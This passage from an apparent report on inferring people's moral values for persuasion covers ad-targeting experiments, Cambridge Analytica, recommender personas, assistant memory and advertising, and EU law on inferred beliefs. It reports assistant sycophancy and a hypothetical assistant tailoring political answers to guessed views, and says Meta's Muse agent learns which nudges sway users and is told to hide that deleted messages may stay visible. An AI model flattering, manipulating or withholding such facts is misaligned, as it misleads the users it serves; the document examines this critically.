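| All 1,000,000 | 61% | +4,150 | +2,200 | −1,700 |
| All 1,000,000 | 54% | +3,100 | +800 | −3,800 |
| 200,000 with extreme predictions | 73% | +1,190 | +920 | +380 |
| 200,000 with extreme predictions | 59% | +770 | +360 | −460 |

A larger audience increases both gains and losses. Being selective about the audience makes sense when mistakes are serious, but it gives up most of the benefit when they are minor.

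In the column where a mismatch loses less than a match gains, a campaign could choose each reader's tailored message by coin toss and still beat the general message. That would only mean that the general message was weaker than the average tailored one, and the campaign should write a better general message before it pays for profiles. The averages from Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues' meta-analysis show the same pattern. Taken literally, they imply a gain of 0.35 standard deviations from a match and a loss of about 0.28 from a mismatch, so guesses that were right 61% of the time would gain about 0.10, and coin tosses about 0.04.

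### Readers near the middle

The formula treats everyone above the median alike, but a model makes most of its mistakes about people near the middle. Someone barely above average on purity may not mind an appeal to care. Suppose a campaign has two opposite messages, and a reader's response to each changes in proportion to how far their score is from the average. The share of the benefit that remains when scores are guessed is then the correlation $r$ between predicted and measured scores, which is 33% for the binding foundations and 13% for fairness.

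A different assumption gives a much worse result. Simchon and colleagues measured fit as the distance between a reader's openness and the level of openness an advertisement appealed to, and found that ratings fell as the distance grew. If moral messages work like this, and a campaign can adjust each message to any level, the share of the benefit that survives is

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

compared with sending everyone a message suited to the average reader. That is about 6% for the binding foundations and 1% for fairness. A weak model predicts that most people are close to average, so the messages it recommends hardly differ from the one for the average reader.

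Both results assume that scores follow a bell curve. Published accuracy figures therefore aren't enough to determine how much of the benefit remains when values are guessed, because that also depends on how people respond to a message that fits them only roughly.

### The cost of a wrong profile

Hackenburg and Margetts gave one group of readers messages that GPT-4 wrote from their real demographic and political attributes, a second group messages written from false attributes, and a third group the model's best general message. Averaged over four issues, support moved by 4.83 percentage points with the correct attributes, 3.12 with the false ones and 6.20 with the general message.

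$b$ is negative on these averages, so no level of accuracy would make tailoring worthwhile. If 61% of readers got a message fitted to their real attributes and the rest got one fitted to false attributes, the average would be about 4.2 points, two fewer than with the general message. But these estimates are uncertain. The general message clearly beat messages based on false attributes, but chance could explain the differences between messages based on correct attributes and each of the other two types.

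How much a wrong profile weakened persuasion also varied by issue. On support for NATO, messages based on correct attributes moved people by 5.62 points, and those based on false attributes by only 0.96. On digital privacy, the two figures were 8.02 and 8.03. A campaign would therefore need to estimate $c$ separately for each issue, and a mistake about a reader's moral values might weaken a message more or less than a mistake about their age or party.

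### Advertisements aimed by a single Like

The best-known field evidence comes from three Facebook advertising campaigns that Matz and colleagues reported in 2017, which reached about 3.7 million people. The campaigns concerned personality traits and consumer products rather than moral values, but in two of them the researchers had to guess each audience's personality from Likes, so the results already include the effect of wrong guesses.

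The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for seven days. The researchers chose the ten pages with the most extraverted fans and the ten with the most introverted, then showed each audience some advertisements written for extraverts and some written for introverts. Of the 3.1 million women reached, 390 bought something. The table gives purchases per 100,000 women reached.

| | Advertisements for introverts | Advertisements for extraverts |
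|---|---|---|
| Fans of pages that introverts like | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Fans of pages that extraverts like | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Women who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.90), but no more likely to click. Matching produced about five more purchases per 100,000 women. This could still be valuable to a retailer, because advertising cost about £8 per purchase with a match and £10 to £16 without one.

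The 54% advantage is over mismatched advertisements. The same table allows a rough comparison with the best single choice, showing everybody the advertisements for introverts. Those brought 13.6 purchases per 100,000 across both audiences, while matching brought 15.1, about 11% more. All of that gain comes from the extraverted audience, where 117 women bought after seeing the matching advertisements and 90 after seeing the ones for introverts. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten.

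The second campaign promoted a crossword app with advertisements for people high or low in openness. It reached 84,176 people, of whom 500 installed the app. Matching raised installations by a factor of 1.31 overall, but the increase came only from the less open audience, of whom 0.96% installed the app after the matching advertisement and 0.41% after the mismatched one. Among the more open audience, the figures were 0.48% and 0.53%. Showing everybody the advertisement for less open people would have worked at least as well as matching.

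For the third campaign, the researchers used an audience that a games company was already targeting, fans of similar games, and inferred from their Likes that they were rather introverted. The company's usual advertisement promised "intense action". The tailored one began "Phew! Hard day?" and suggested a puzzle to relax with. It brought in 15% more installations (confidence interval 5% to 27%). A campaign would want this comparison with a general message, but everyone in the audience got the same tailored text, so the result shows the value of knowing an audience rather than each person in it. The new text may also have appealed more to everybody, although Matz and colleagues report additional evidence that this does not fully explain the result.

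In these campaigns, the researchers picked the pages with the most extreme fans and ignored the millions of users who liked none of them, like the campaign that writes only to people with extreme predictions. A system for profiling everybody would lack this advantage. The researchers also noted that the meaning of a Like can change. Liking *Game of Thrones* may have been a good sign of introversion when the series began in 2011, but a weaker one once it had a mass audience.

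### Who saw which advertisement

The objection by Eckles, Gordon and Johnson concerns how Facebook decides who sees an advertisement. Each time a user could see one, the advertisements aimed at that user compete in an auction. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid and the system's prediction of how the user will respond. If the system had found that a lively advertisement attracted students and a quiet one attracted older women with more money, the quiet one might have sold more cosmetics because of who saw it.

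In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the original researchers accepted that such algorithms could threaten the validity of field studies in general, but argued that they were unlikely to explain the pattern in their own results. Uneven delivery could have produced the pattern in the beauty campaign only if, in both audiences, it showed the matching advertisements to people who were more likely to buy. That is possible, because the system looks for people who will respond to each advertisement, but a general bias towards one version would not be enough.

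The crossword campaign is more concerning. In the less open audience, Facebook showed the matching advertisement to 18,210 people and the mismatched one to only 8,926. In the more open audience, the figures were 29,277 and 27,763. Delivery was therefore uneven in the audience that produced nearly all of the effect, although this doesn't prove that different kinds of people saw the two versions.

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed that the problem is common. The researchers checked 181,890 tests in which advertisers had compared versions of a campaign, to see whether the people who saw each version differed on 86 characteristics, including age, gender and the numbers that Meta's systems use to represent a user. In 22% of these comparisons, the groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations.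 Four of the five researchers work for Meta at least part-time, and the fifth, Brett Gordon, is one of the critics from 2018.

Burtch and colleagues also examined 3,204 tests of another kind, in which Facebook randomly withholds a campaign's advertisements from some users. Facebook removes an advertisement only after the auction has selected it, so the people who see it are comparable to those who would have seen it. Only 0.16% of the comparisons in these tests exceeded the same threshold. Such tests can show whether a campaign increased sales at all.

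Researchers disagree about how far experimenters can avoid the problem when comparing two versions of an advertisement. Braun and Schwartz (2024) argue that the platforms' tools mix the effect of an advertisement's content with the effect of the algorithm's targeting in a way experimenters can't detect. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance when all versions had the same settings for goal, audience, budget, bidding and placement. However, advertisers rarely set up tests this way, and the finding is based on 20 existing tests and one the researchers ran themselves.

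Some of the 54% in the 2017 results may have come from the wording and some from Facebook's own selection of buyers, and the published totals don't show how much came from each. This matters to anyone who cites the results as proof that fitting words to a personality changes behaviour. An advertiser who wants to know which campaign will sell more may not mind, since the same algorithm will deliver the advertisements afterwards.

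### Targeting by known characteristics

A campaign that knows some facts about its audience can instead test many messages and find out which works best on which group, without inferring anyone's values. *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, tested this approach, as MIT News' *Study* describes.

In the first stage, more than 23,000 people read basic information about either an immigration bill or a universal basic income, and some also watched one of many video advertisements about that policy. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the responses to predict which advertisement would work best on each kind of person. In the second stage, they randomly assigned over 5,000 new people to the advertisement the model chose for them, the one that had performed best overall, a randomly chosen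 one, or none.

Targeting by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the advertisement that had tested best. This is stronger evidence for targeting than a comparison with mismatched messages, because the alternative was already known to be good. But targeting by more characteristics, up to four in total, brought no further benefit, even though moral values were among those available.

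The advantage of targeting varied widely between the two policies. On immigration, targeting was more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, according to Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm that summarised the study. In a second experiment, Tappin and colleagues chose both the issue and the advertisement for each person, and found no evidence that this worked better than a single well-tested advertisement.

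These results are discouraging for a campaign that is thinking of guessing people's moral values. The most useful single fact about a person may be one the campaign already knows. Adding known moral values to other characteristics didn't help, so adding a noisy guess at them probably wouldn't either. But the result covers only the advertisements tested, which did not include a separate version for each moral foundation. If the videos all made similar moral arguments, there would be little for a person's moral profile to predict.

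Tappin's method also shows why questionnaire-based results are not a strict upper limit. A model can learn directly that fans of a certain singer respond to a certain advertisement, without estimating anyone's purity score. Companies are well placed to do this because they can see who bought their products. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that political campaigns find it much harder to get reliable information about attitudes and votes, so they can't keep correcting their targeting as companies can.

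### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica became the best-known example of guessing people's traits from Likes because its own executives advertised it as one. According to Simchon and colleagues, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted the company in 2016 as able to change people's votes by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company would infer traits such as personality from online behaviour and personal data, then write messages to suit them. Matz and colleagues tested the same two steps with beauty products.

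According to Hackenburg and Margetts, the company used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 American presidential election. Likes predict personality only modestly, so the company would have mislabeled many voters even with a full record for each one.

Nobody has established how many votes, if any, the company changed. Simchon and colleagues, who regard microtargeting as a real danger, say that the company's effect is hard to determine and that its early claims were "most likely exaggerated". Measuring the effect would have required withholding the advertisements from a random group of voters and comparing their votes with those of the voters who were targeted. A candidate's victory doesn't show that the advertisements worked, because rallies, television coverage and the opponent could also have affected the result.

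There were also reports that a presidential campaign had used psychological profiles to keep some people from voting, but Matz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it was uncertain whether they were true. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* gives a general reason to take such claims seriously, which is that an advertisement may affect the group it targets even if it has no effect on the average voter. This supports studying targeted groups separately, but it is not evidence that guessing their personalities made the difference, because a campaign can select people by race, district or age without a psychological profile.

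A British parliamentary committee condemned the practice regardless of whether it had worked. According to Simchon and colleagues, the committee found that relentless targeting of people's fears and prejudices was more invasive than obvious falsehoods and contributed to a crisis of democracy. The company closed in 2018, after several countries opened investigations. The scandal shows that a company was willing to sell psychological targeting and that campaigns were willing to buy it, but not that the targeting worked.

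### A charity experiment that would have used both steps

In the same year, Erceg, Burghart and colleagues (2018) published a plan similar to the river-cleanup charity example. In *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*, they proposed to ask people for donations using appeals based on different moral foundations, and to explore whether Facebook data could predict those people's foundations.

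Participants would complete the MFQ and then see one of three appeals, chosen at random, for either a children's charity or one that supports refugees. The individualising appeal was about compassion, suffering and justice. The binding appeal was about civic duty, and about religious and national leaders fulfilling their obligations. The third made no moral argument. Half of the participants would also read that most people in similar studies had donated. Everyone would then say how much of a £50 gift card they would give away if they won it. The researchers would hold the three winners to their answers, which would make the donations somewhat more realistic than hypothetical ones. The researchers planned for about 527 participants.

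A pilot with 50 people showed how hard it is to write an appeal that carries only the intended values. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the binding appeal's reliance on authority at 4.90 and on loyalty at 4.50, as intended. But they rated its reliance on purity at only 3.38, below care at 3.92. The appeal might have had little to offer someone who valued purity above all. Even a perfect guess about a reader's values is of limited use if the message doesn't express them.

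Erceg and colleagues made the prediction step optional because of Facebook's new restrictions on outside apps. Even with that step, their design would not have tested the whole procedure, because it assigned appeals at random rather than by the guesses from Facebook, and compared them with questionnaire scores.

An experiment that tested inferring values and matching appeals to them together would need three groups. One would get the best general appeal, another an appeal chosen from each person's Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) scores, and the third an appeal chosen from a model's guesses about each person's values. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of matching, and the difference between the first and third would show how much of that effect remained when the values were guessed.

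The difficulty is that the experiment would have to be very large. Suppose appeals chosen from MFQ scores beat the general appeal by 0.2 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula given earlier, about 390 people per group would usually be enough to detect this. If appeals chosen from guessed scores kept 22% of that benefit, the difference would shrink to 0.044 standard deviations, and the experiment would need about 8,100 people per group. The LikeYouth app collected fewer than half as many usable sets of MFQ answers in total as one such group would need.

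But the only people who have to answer the MFQ are those used to train the model and those whose appeals are matched to their questionnaire answers. A platform or a large charity could train the model on a few thousand volunteers, then randomly assign several hundred thousand donors to receive either the best general appeal or the one the model recommends, and count the donations from each group.

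## How recommenders and chat assistants build and use such profiles

To run such a trial, a platform would have to collect questionnaire answers and train a model to predict values. Ordinary recommenders and chat assistants can respond to people's values without doing either. A recommender may build an implicit profile, learning that people who watch gospel choirs also tend to watch sermons without recording that anyone is religious. Some systems write an explicit profile in words, such as "enjoys gospel music and home baking". A chat assistant can also adapt its answers to what it has stored about a user, or to what the user's tone and remarks suggest.

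### Implicit profiles

Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a list of numbers. A simplified version for videos works as follows.

1. Give every user and every video a list of arbitrary numbers.
2. Multiply each of the user's numbers by the matching number for a video and add up the results. This is the user's score for that video.
3. Compare the scores with what people actually watched, and adjust the numbers to raise the scores of those videos and lower the others.
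4. Repeat this until the scores predict viewing well, then show each user the videos with the highest scores.

If $u$ is the user's list and $q$ the video's, the score is

$$s = u_1 q_1 + u_2 q_2 + \dots + u_k q_k$$

Suppose a woman who watches gospel choirs has the numbers 0.8 and 0.1. A sermon with 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.74 for her, while a horror trailer with −0.5 and 0.6 scores −0.34, so the system shows her the sermon. The first number may well correlate with purity, because churchgoers watch similar videos, but no one has labeled it.

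The 2013 study of Likes compressed its data in much the same way, then used questionnaires to link the resulting numbers to personality. A recommender can skip that last step because it only has to predict what people will watch. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes predictions of this general kind, based on what and whom a user has recently followed, liked or engaged with.

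An implicit profile records what users do, but not whether they approve of the content. An atheist who watches sermons to mock them may end up with nearly the same profile as a believer and be recommended more sermons. Deleting labels such as "religious" or "conservative" from a database also has little effect if the system never used those labels.

### Google's written personas

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes an explicit profile of each user. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, tested it on a commercial video platform with billions of users.

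The input is a long history of the videos a person has watched, excluding any they reported as a bad experience. The system groups similar videos, samples a few from each group and gives the language model their titles. Titles worked better than full descriptions, which often contain promotional text and music credits. Grouping also made the results more specific. From one user's ungrouped history, the model produced only "bengali tv shows", but from the grouped history it named individual series.

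For each group, the model writes a short label for the existing interest and suggests three related topics that might be new to the person. The persona is a list of these topics, not a description of character or values. A classifier removes labels it flags as unsafe or sensitive, and the system then uses the person's previous persona instead. Wang and colleagues don't say whether "sensitive" covers religion or politics.

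Large models wrote better personas but cost too much to run for every user, so the researchers trained a much smaller model to imitate a large one. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the example personas for this training from the histories of tens of thousands of consenting users. The small model writes personas in the background, so a new one is ready for the user's next visit.

When a user asks for recommendations, the system picks one existing interest and one suggested topic at random from the user's persona. It finds videos related to each, and the platform's usual recommender uses the implicit profile to choose the ones that best suit the user. Those videos then compete with the platform's other candidates for a place on the screen.

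In a survey of thousands of American users, more than 80% said a label described three of their watched videos very or extremely closely, and 71% were strongly interested in more videos on the topic. In another survey, 57% preferred the new labels to those from an older method, and 20% rated the two equally. These are good results for naming a topic, but judging labels for a few remembered videos is much easier than judging a description of one's whole outlook. The main complaints were that the system missed important interests, inferred interests from occasional viewing, mentioned old interests and repeated itself.

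The researchers also ran a live experiment for more than 30 days. Personas raised watch time by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. Both gains were statistically significant, but 0.04% is only about 1.4 seconds per hour of viewing. Most of the increase in watch time that users found satisfying came from less active users. The number of topics people engaged with also rose by 0.04%.

Videos from the suggested new topics were shown about 41% less often than videos from existing interests, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the suggestions uncover interests a conventional recommender misses. Another explanation is that the platform showed only the most promising of the unfamiliar videos. Picking interests at random, rather than describing them in words, may also account for some of the overall gain, because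 it brought back older interests that the usual system neglected.

Someone could give a persona to another language model and ask it to guess the user's moral foundations. A persona that listed Latin hymns and Lenten recipes would offer some clues. Wang and colleagues did not try this, and they found only that written topics can slightly improve recommendations.

### The model's own preferences

A language model that selects posts may favour some kinds of content whatever the user's profile contains. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10,000 posts from X by 1,000 people who had reported their demographic characteristics in a survey. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI repeatedly chose 10 posts from pools of 100. The researchers varied the instructions, for example asking for popular, informative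 or controversial posts, and how much information the models received about each post and its author.

The models tended to recommend longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, even when given only the text. Under a neutral instruction, the share of posts about news and social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they recommended than among those they did not.

These preferences affected whose posts the models selected. Left-leaning authors were overrepresented by 3.8 percentage points and right-leaning authors by 2.6, while centrists were underrepresented by 4.9. People aged 65 and over were also overrepresented, partly because they write about news much more often. Telling the models about the authors' backgrounds made little further difference when the models could already see the text and the platform's data on likes and followers.

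The study did not give the models reader profiles, so it can't show how they would serve people with different values. But it suggests that a model asked to find posts for a reader who values loyalty might rank a long, angry post about traitors above a short tribute to a retiring firefighter. The reader's feed would then reflect the model's bias toward argument as well as the reader's values.

### Memory in chat assistants

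An assistant without memory can adapt only to the current conversation. If a user mentions that she is choosing a Bible for her goddaughter, the model can take her faith into account in its next reply. An assistant with memory may also do so months later. The system stores a fact or preference, retrieves what seems relevant when the user writes again, and gives it to the model along with the new message, so the model's parameters don't have to change.

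ChatGPT originally relied on a list of saved memories. In April 2025, OpenAI added a process it calls "dreaming", which selects useful information from past chats in the background. Memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help pages. In June 2026, the company introduced a system that updates memories automatically and writes a summary for the user to review. Thurrott quotes OpenAI's explanation that older memories often became outdated or contradicted each other, as when one recorded marathon training and another recorded a sprained ankle.

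Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test results. ChatGPT followed users' preferences 71.3% of the time in 2026, up from 55.3% in 2025, and its factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. These tests measure whether the assistant remembers and uses what people have told it, not how well it infers values they have never mentioned.

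### Conversations as a source for advertising

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose content and advertisements on its platforms in most regions. Meta (2025) gives the example of a user who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for boots. Naidu (2025) notes in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Instagram's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell Meta AI about a user.

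Meta says it does not use conversations about sensitive topics, including religious views, political views and philosophical beliefs, to show people advertisements. The promise does not mention recommended posts, so it leaves open whether a conversation about someone's faith can affect which groups or videos Facebook suggests. It is also unclear whether the promise covers indirect clues. Conversations about choir practice or fasting recipes might not count as "religious views", but they can reveal much the same thing.

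OpenAI began showing ads to some American ChatGPT users on 9 February 2026. By August it had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear below answers on the free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go. A user who asks about recipes might see one for a grocery delivery service. If personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats, memories and earlier reactions to ads to choose which ads to show.

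OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that advertisers never see people's chats or memories and cannot influence answers. The company does not allow political advertising and does not place advertisements near conversations on sensitive topics, including health and politics. That placement rule does not bar OpenAI from using a political conversation to choose a later advertisement. Advertisers can provide "targeting selections", but OpenAI does not list moral values among the signals it uses.

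### Personal agents

A personal agent is an assistant that can act through a user's accounts, for example by reading email, booking travel or buying groceries. It may see far more of a person's life than a music service or a survey does. OpenAI introduced its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and extended them in December to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that they "learn what matters to you" and look for ways to help before a user asks. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch announcement, adds that a dot learns the user's preferences and way of thinking, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. These statements don't establish that Dots build moral profiles, because "what matters to you" could mean a budget or a sense of duty.

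More is known about Muse, the agent that Meta launched the same month, because users can open many of its files. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed its internal instructions. Every hour, Muse updates its notes on the user and people mentioned in the user's messages, including their shared interests, disputes and alliances. It tries to infer goals that users "have not said out loud", and records which kinds of prompt influence them. One example in the instructions is a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. Meta did not dispute these findings.

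An agent that learns which nudges work on a person doesn't need to infer the person's values first. If a man cancels a purchase whenever Muse mentions his children, Muse can learn to mention them without estimating how much he cares about family or duty. This would resemble the advertising method that learns directly which message works on which kind of person, except that Muse would learn from one person's responses over months. TIME found instructions to learn about nudges, but no evidence that this made Muse better at persuading anyone.

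Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that its advertising systems do not receive Muse conversations or the data stored on a user's virtual machine, the private cloud computer on which each Muse runs. A conversation about hiking boots could therefore influence the advertisements a person sees if they had it with Meta AI, but not with Muse. Meta does use de-identified lessons from Muse agents to improve the product. According to TIME, these include lessons about when nudges are most persuasive.

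Fried (2026) reports in *Meta's new motto* that Meta expects to profit from Muse partly by taking a small fee on transactions. This would give Meta a reason to encourage purchases even without showing ads or sharing the data with advertisers.

None of these documents from Google, Meta and OpenAI mentions moral foundations, and none of the outside reports on their products describes a company inferring them. Companies don't publish everything they do, so they could still be inferring them. But they may have little use for moral foundation scores, because a video service can increase viewing, and a shop can increase sales, by predicting behaviour directly.

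### Agreeing with a user's guessed politics

Suppose two people ask an assistant whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. One has previously asked about bicycle repairs and vegan recipes, the other about pickup trucks and church suppers. The assistant could use this history to choose relevant examples, such as bus routes for one and parking for the other. But it could also use it to guess their politics and tell each person what they probably want to hear.

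Researchers call a chat assistant's excessive agreement with users "sycophancy". It can arise because developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering and agreeable, and said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. The incident is not evidence that GPT-4o changed its political answers to suit guesses about its users.

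The 2026 studies cover parts of the process. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant may be able to guess a user's political party from a long chat history. In Crabtree and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o adapted its arguments only slightly, even when it was given people's actual MFQ scores. The researchers also told it which side to argue for, so the experiment didn't test whether it would change sides to please someone.

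A direct test would put the same political question to an assistant many times, with different histories in its memory. If $L$ is a history typical of liberals and $C$ one typical of conservatives, neither of which mentions politics, the effect of the guess is

$$D = P(\text{supports the charge} \mid L) - P(\text{supports the charge} \mid C)$$

If the assistant supported the charge in 70% of its answers with the first history and 40% with the second, $D$ would be 30 percentage points. Both histories should give the same city, income and travel needs, since differences in these could justify different advice. Running the test again with memory off would show how often the assistant supports the charge by default.

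Adapting answers to a guess about a user's values would also fail some users. A Democrat who drives a pickup might keep getting conservative answers and conclude that the assistant itself was conservative. A user who agreed with the answers would be even less likely to notice the adaptation, because the answers would seem sensible.

### Ranking by values the user has chosen

The same technology could give users more say over what they see. Pagan and colleagues note that researchers are developing feeds that use language models to rank posts by values users specify, and that Instagram already lets users edit the topics behind their recommendations. Editing topics gives users less control, because someone who asks for more posts about football could get either a tribute to a loyal captain or abuse of the referee.

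In a simple system for ranking by values, the user first chooses how much weight to give each value. A language model estimates how strongly each post expresses them, and the system adds this to its usual prediction of engagement:

$$\text{score} = e + \lambda \sum_v w_v x_v$$

Here $e$ is predicted engagement, $w_v$ is the weight the user has given value $v$, $x_v$ is how strongly the post expresses that value, and $\lambda$ sets how much the values count overall. For example, a user might give care a weight of 1 and every other value a weight of 0. An insult aimed at a politician has a predicted engagement of 0.8 and a care score of 0.1, while a neighbour's appeal for a food bank has 0.5 and 0.9. When $\lambda$ is 0, the insult ranks first. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the appeal ranks first, with a total of 0.95 against 0.85 for the insult.

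The system no longer has to infer the user's values, but it still has to identify the values in posts, and Epstein and colleagues found that human readers often disagree about which values a post expresses. Someone who asks for more posts expressing care may therefore get ones that a model labels as caring but they find patronising. The Pagan study's results also suggest checking whether asking for one value changes the feed in other ways, such as adding more news or longer posts.

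A good trial would compare a feed ranked by values that users chose with the usual feed and with one that only showed fewer hostile posts. Without the third feed, researchers might attribute an improvement to the value-based ranking when it came from reducing hostile posts. They should also ask participants weeks later whether they still endorse what they saw, since an immediate rating may reflect only the pleasure of having a choice.

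### Asking or guessing

Asking people about their values is usually more accurate than guessing from their tastes, even with very few questions. The reliability of the MFQ gives a rough idea of how few. If all six questions for a foundation are equally good and the full scale has a reliability of $\alpha$, then $n$ of them have a reliability of

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\alpha}{6 - (6-n)\alpha}$$

The score from those $n$ questions should correlate at $\sqrt{\rho_n\,\alpha}$ with the score from a separate, equally good set of six questions. The table uses Cronbach's alpha from Kalimeri and colleagues' American sample as the reliability, and shows these correlations as the share of people each method would place in the correct half. The last column gives the best results from the same people's browsing and app use.

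| | One question | Two questions | Six questions | Browsing and apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 66% | 70% | 77% | 56% |
| Authority | 66% | 70% | 76% | 61% |
| Purity | 70% | 75% | 81% | 62% |

A single question would thus predict all three foundations better than a month of browsing data. The advantage may be somewhat smaller, because real questions vary in quality and people answer more consistently within one sitting than they would a year later. A company with years of conversations might also guess better than a model that knows only which sites people visit.

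Direct questions have other limitations. Many people ignore them, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Some respondents describe the person they would like to be, which misleads a persuader but may be what a feed designer wants to know.

A system could combine the methods by guessing a profile and asking the user to correct it. Wang and colleagues plan to let users refine their personas. Correcting a profile takes less effort than filling in a questionnaire, but people tend to accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves. Few would probably dispute "You care deeply about fairness." A better prompt would offer a choice, such as between more posts about equal treatment and more about rewarding effort.

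### What users can see, correct or switch off

The companies offer quite different controls. The entries below come from their announcements and help pages and from the reports by TIME and Fried. TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* adds that people who use Meta AI cannot opt out of having their chats used to personalise what they see.

| | What users can see | What they can change | What remains |
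|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI chats used for recommendations | The resulting posts and advertisements | Advertising preferences, feed settings and which accounts they link | Use of the chats for personalisation |
| ChatGPT memory | A summary of what it remembers | Memory settings and individual memories | Past chats after memory is off, and saved memories after a chat is deleted |
| ChatGPT advertisements | Advertising history, topics and reasons for an advertisement | Personalisation, and the use of past chats and memory | Advertisements based on the current chat |
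| Muse | Its notes and many of its instructions | Connected apps, use of chats for training, and specific memories | The original message after Muse "forgets" something |

Some of these controls are easy to misunderstand. According to OpenAI, a user who deletes a ChatGPT conversation about losing her faith must also delete any saved memory of it. TIME reports that Muse's instructions bar it from mentioning that a message may still be visible after its contents are removed from Muse's memory. Meta also uses Muse chats to train its models unless the user turns this off.

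Users have more control over what a dot does than over what it infers about them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says users choose which apps to connect and what a dot may do on its own, and can set further preferences with Custom Rules. A rule can stop a dot from sending an email without permission, but that does not correct what the dot has inferred about the user.

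Implicit profiles are even harder to correct. A user can delete the sentence "attends church every Sunday" from a memory summary, but a recommender that suggests sermons relies on numbers that contain no such sentence. Removing old videos from a watch history or asking for fewer sermons may change the suggestions, but it does not show the user what the system had learned. The friends and relatives in Muse's notes have even less control, because the settings belong to the person whose messages mention them.

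## How the law treats inferred beliefs

Suppose a large social network has never asked a woman about her beliefs, but a model has labelled her "values tradition and authority" because she liked the pages of several country singers and a gospel choir. Advertisers can pay to reach people with that label. In the European Union, the network's duties depend mainly on whether the label reveals a political opinion or a religious or philosophical belief. If it does, the network almost certainly needs her explicit consent, even if the label is wrong. Otherwise, the network has much more freedom. No court appears to have decided whether labels about moral values reveal such opinions or beliefs.

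### Ordinary and special data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, including a company's own conclusions about that person. The network therefore needs a legal basis under Article 6 for keeping the label, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the woman's own interests do not outweigh. She can ask for a copy or correction of the label and stop the network from using it for direct marketing.

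Article 9 sets a stricter rule for "special categories" of data. It prohibits companies from processing data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, ethnic origin or trade union membership, as well as data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, and some genetic and biometric data. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining special category data*, points out that the list is closed, so information can be private or embarrassing without being on it. To process such data, a company needs one of ten exceptions as well as an Article 6 basis, and the only realistic exception for advertisers is explicit consent. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

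The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, advises that explicit consent needs a clear statement that specifies the kind of data and is separate from any other request. A social network would have to ask users something like "May we use your Likes to infer your political, religious or philosophical beliefs?" A company willing to ask that could instead ask users directly about their values, and would get more accurate answers.

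### Two rulings on indirect clues

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided the first important case, C-184/20, in 2022. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. Readers can usually deduce someone's sexual orientation from that name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The Court held that publishing it counted as processing special-category data, because a narrower reading would undermine the protection that Article 9 is meant to give.

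The Court's formal answer covers only sexual orientation and publication online, but its reasoning applies to any data that can indirectly reveal sensitive information. The wording of Article 9 supports this reading more strongly for beliefs, because it refers to data "revealing" beliefs but "concerning" sexual orientation. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought that "revealing" naturally includes deduction. The Court applied the broad reading to both. However, a handful of music Likes does not allow the near-certain deduction that a spouse's name does.

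The second ruling, the CJEU's *Case C-252/21* (2023), came from a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority over data Facebook collected about users' visits to other websites and apps. According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, linking such data to a user's account falls under Article 9 if it can reveal protected information about that user or anyone else. IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms* lists dating apps and political parties' websites among the examples.

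The Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. There is an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the Court said that pressing a Like button meets that condition only if the user has knowingly chosen beforehand to make such data visible to an unlimited number of people.

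Even if the woman made that choice, her public Likes would probably not entitle the network to build a profile of her religion. In C-446/21, decided in 2024, the Court held that a man's mention of his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion did not allow Meta to collect and analyse other data about his orientation for personalised advertising.

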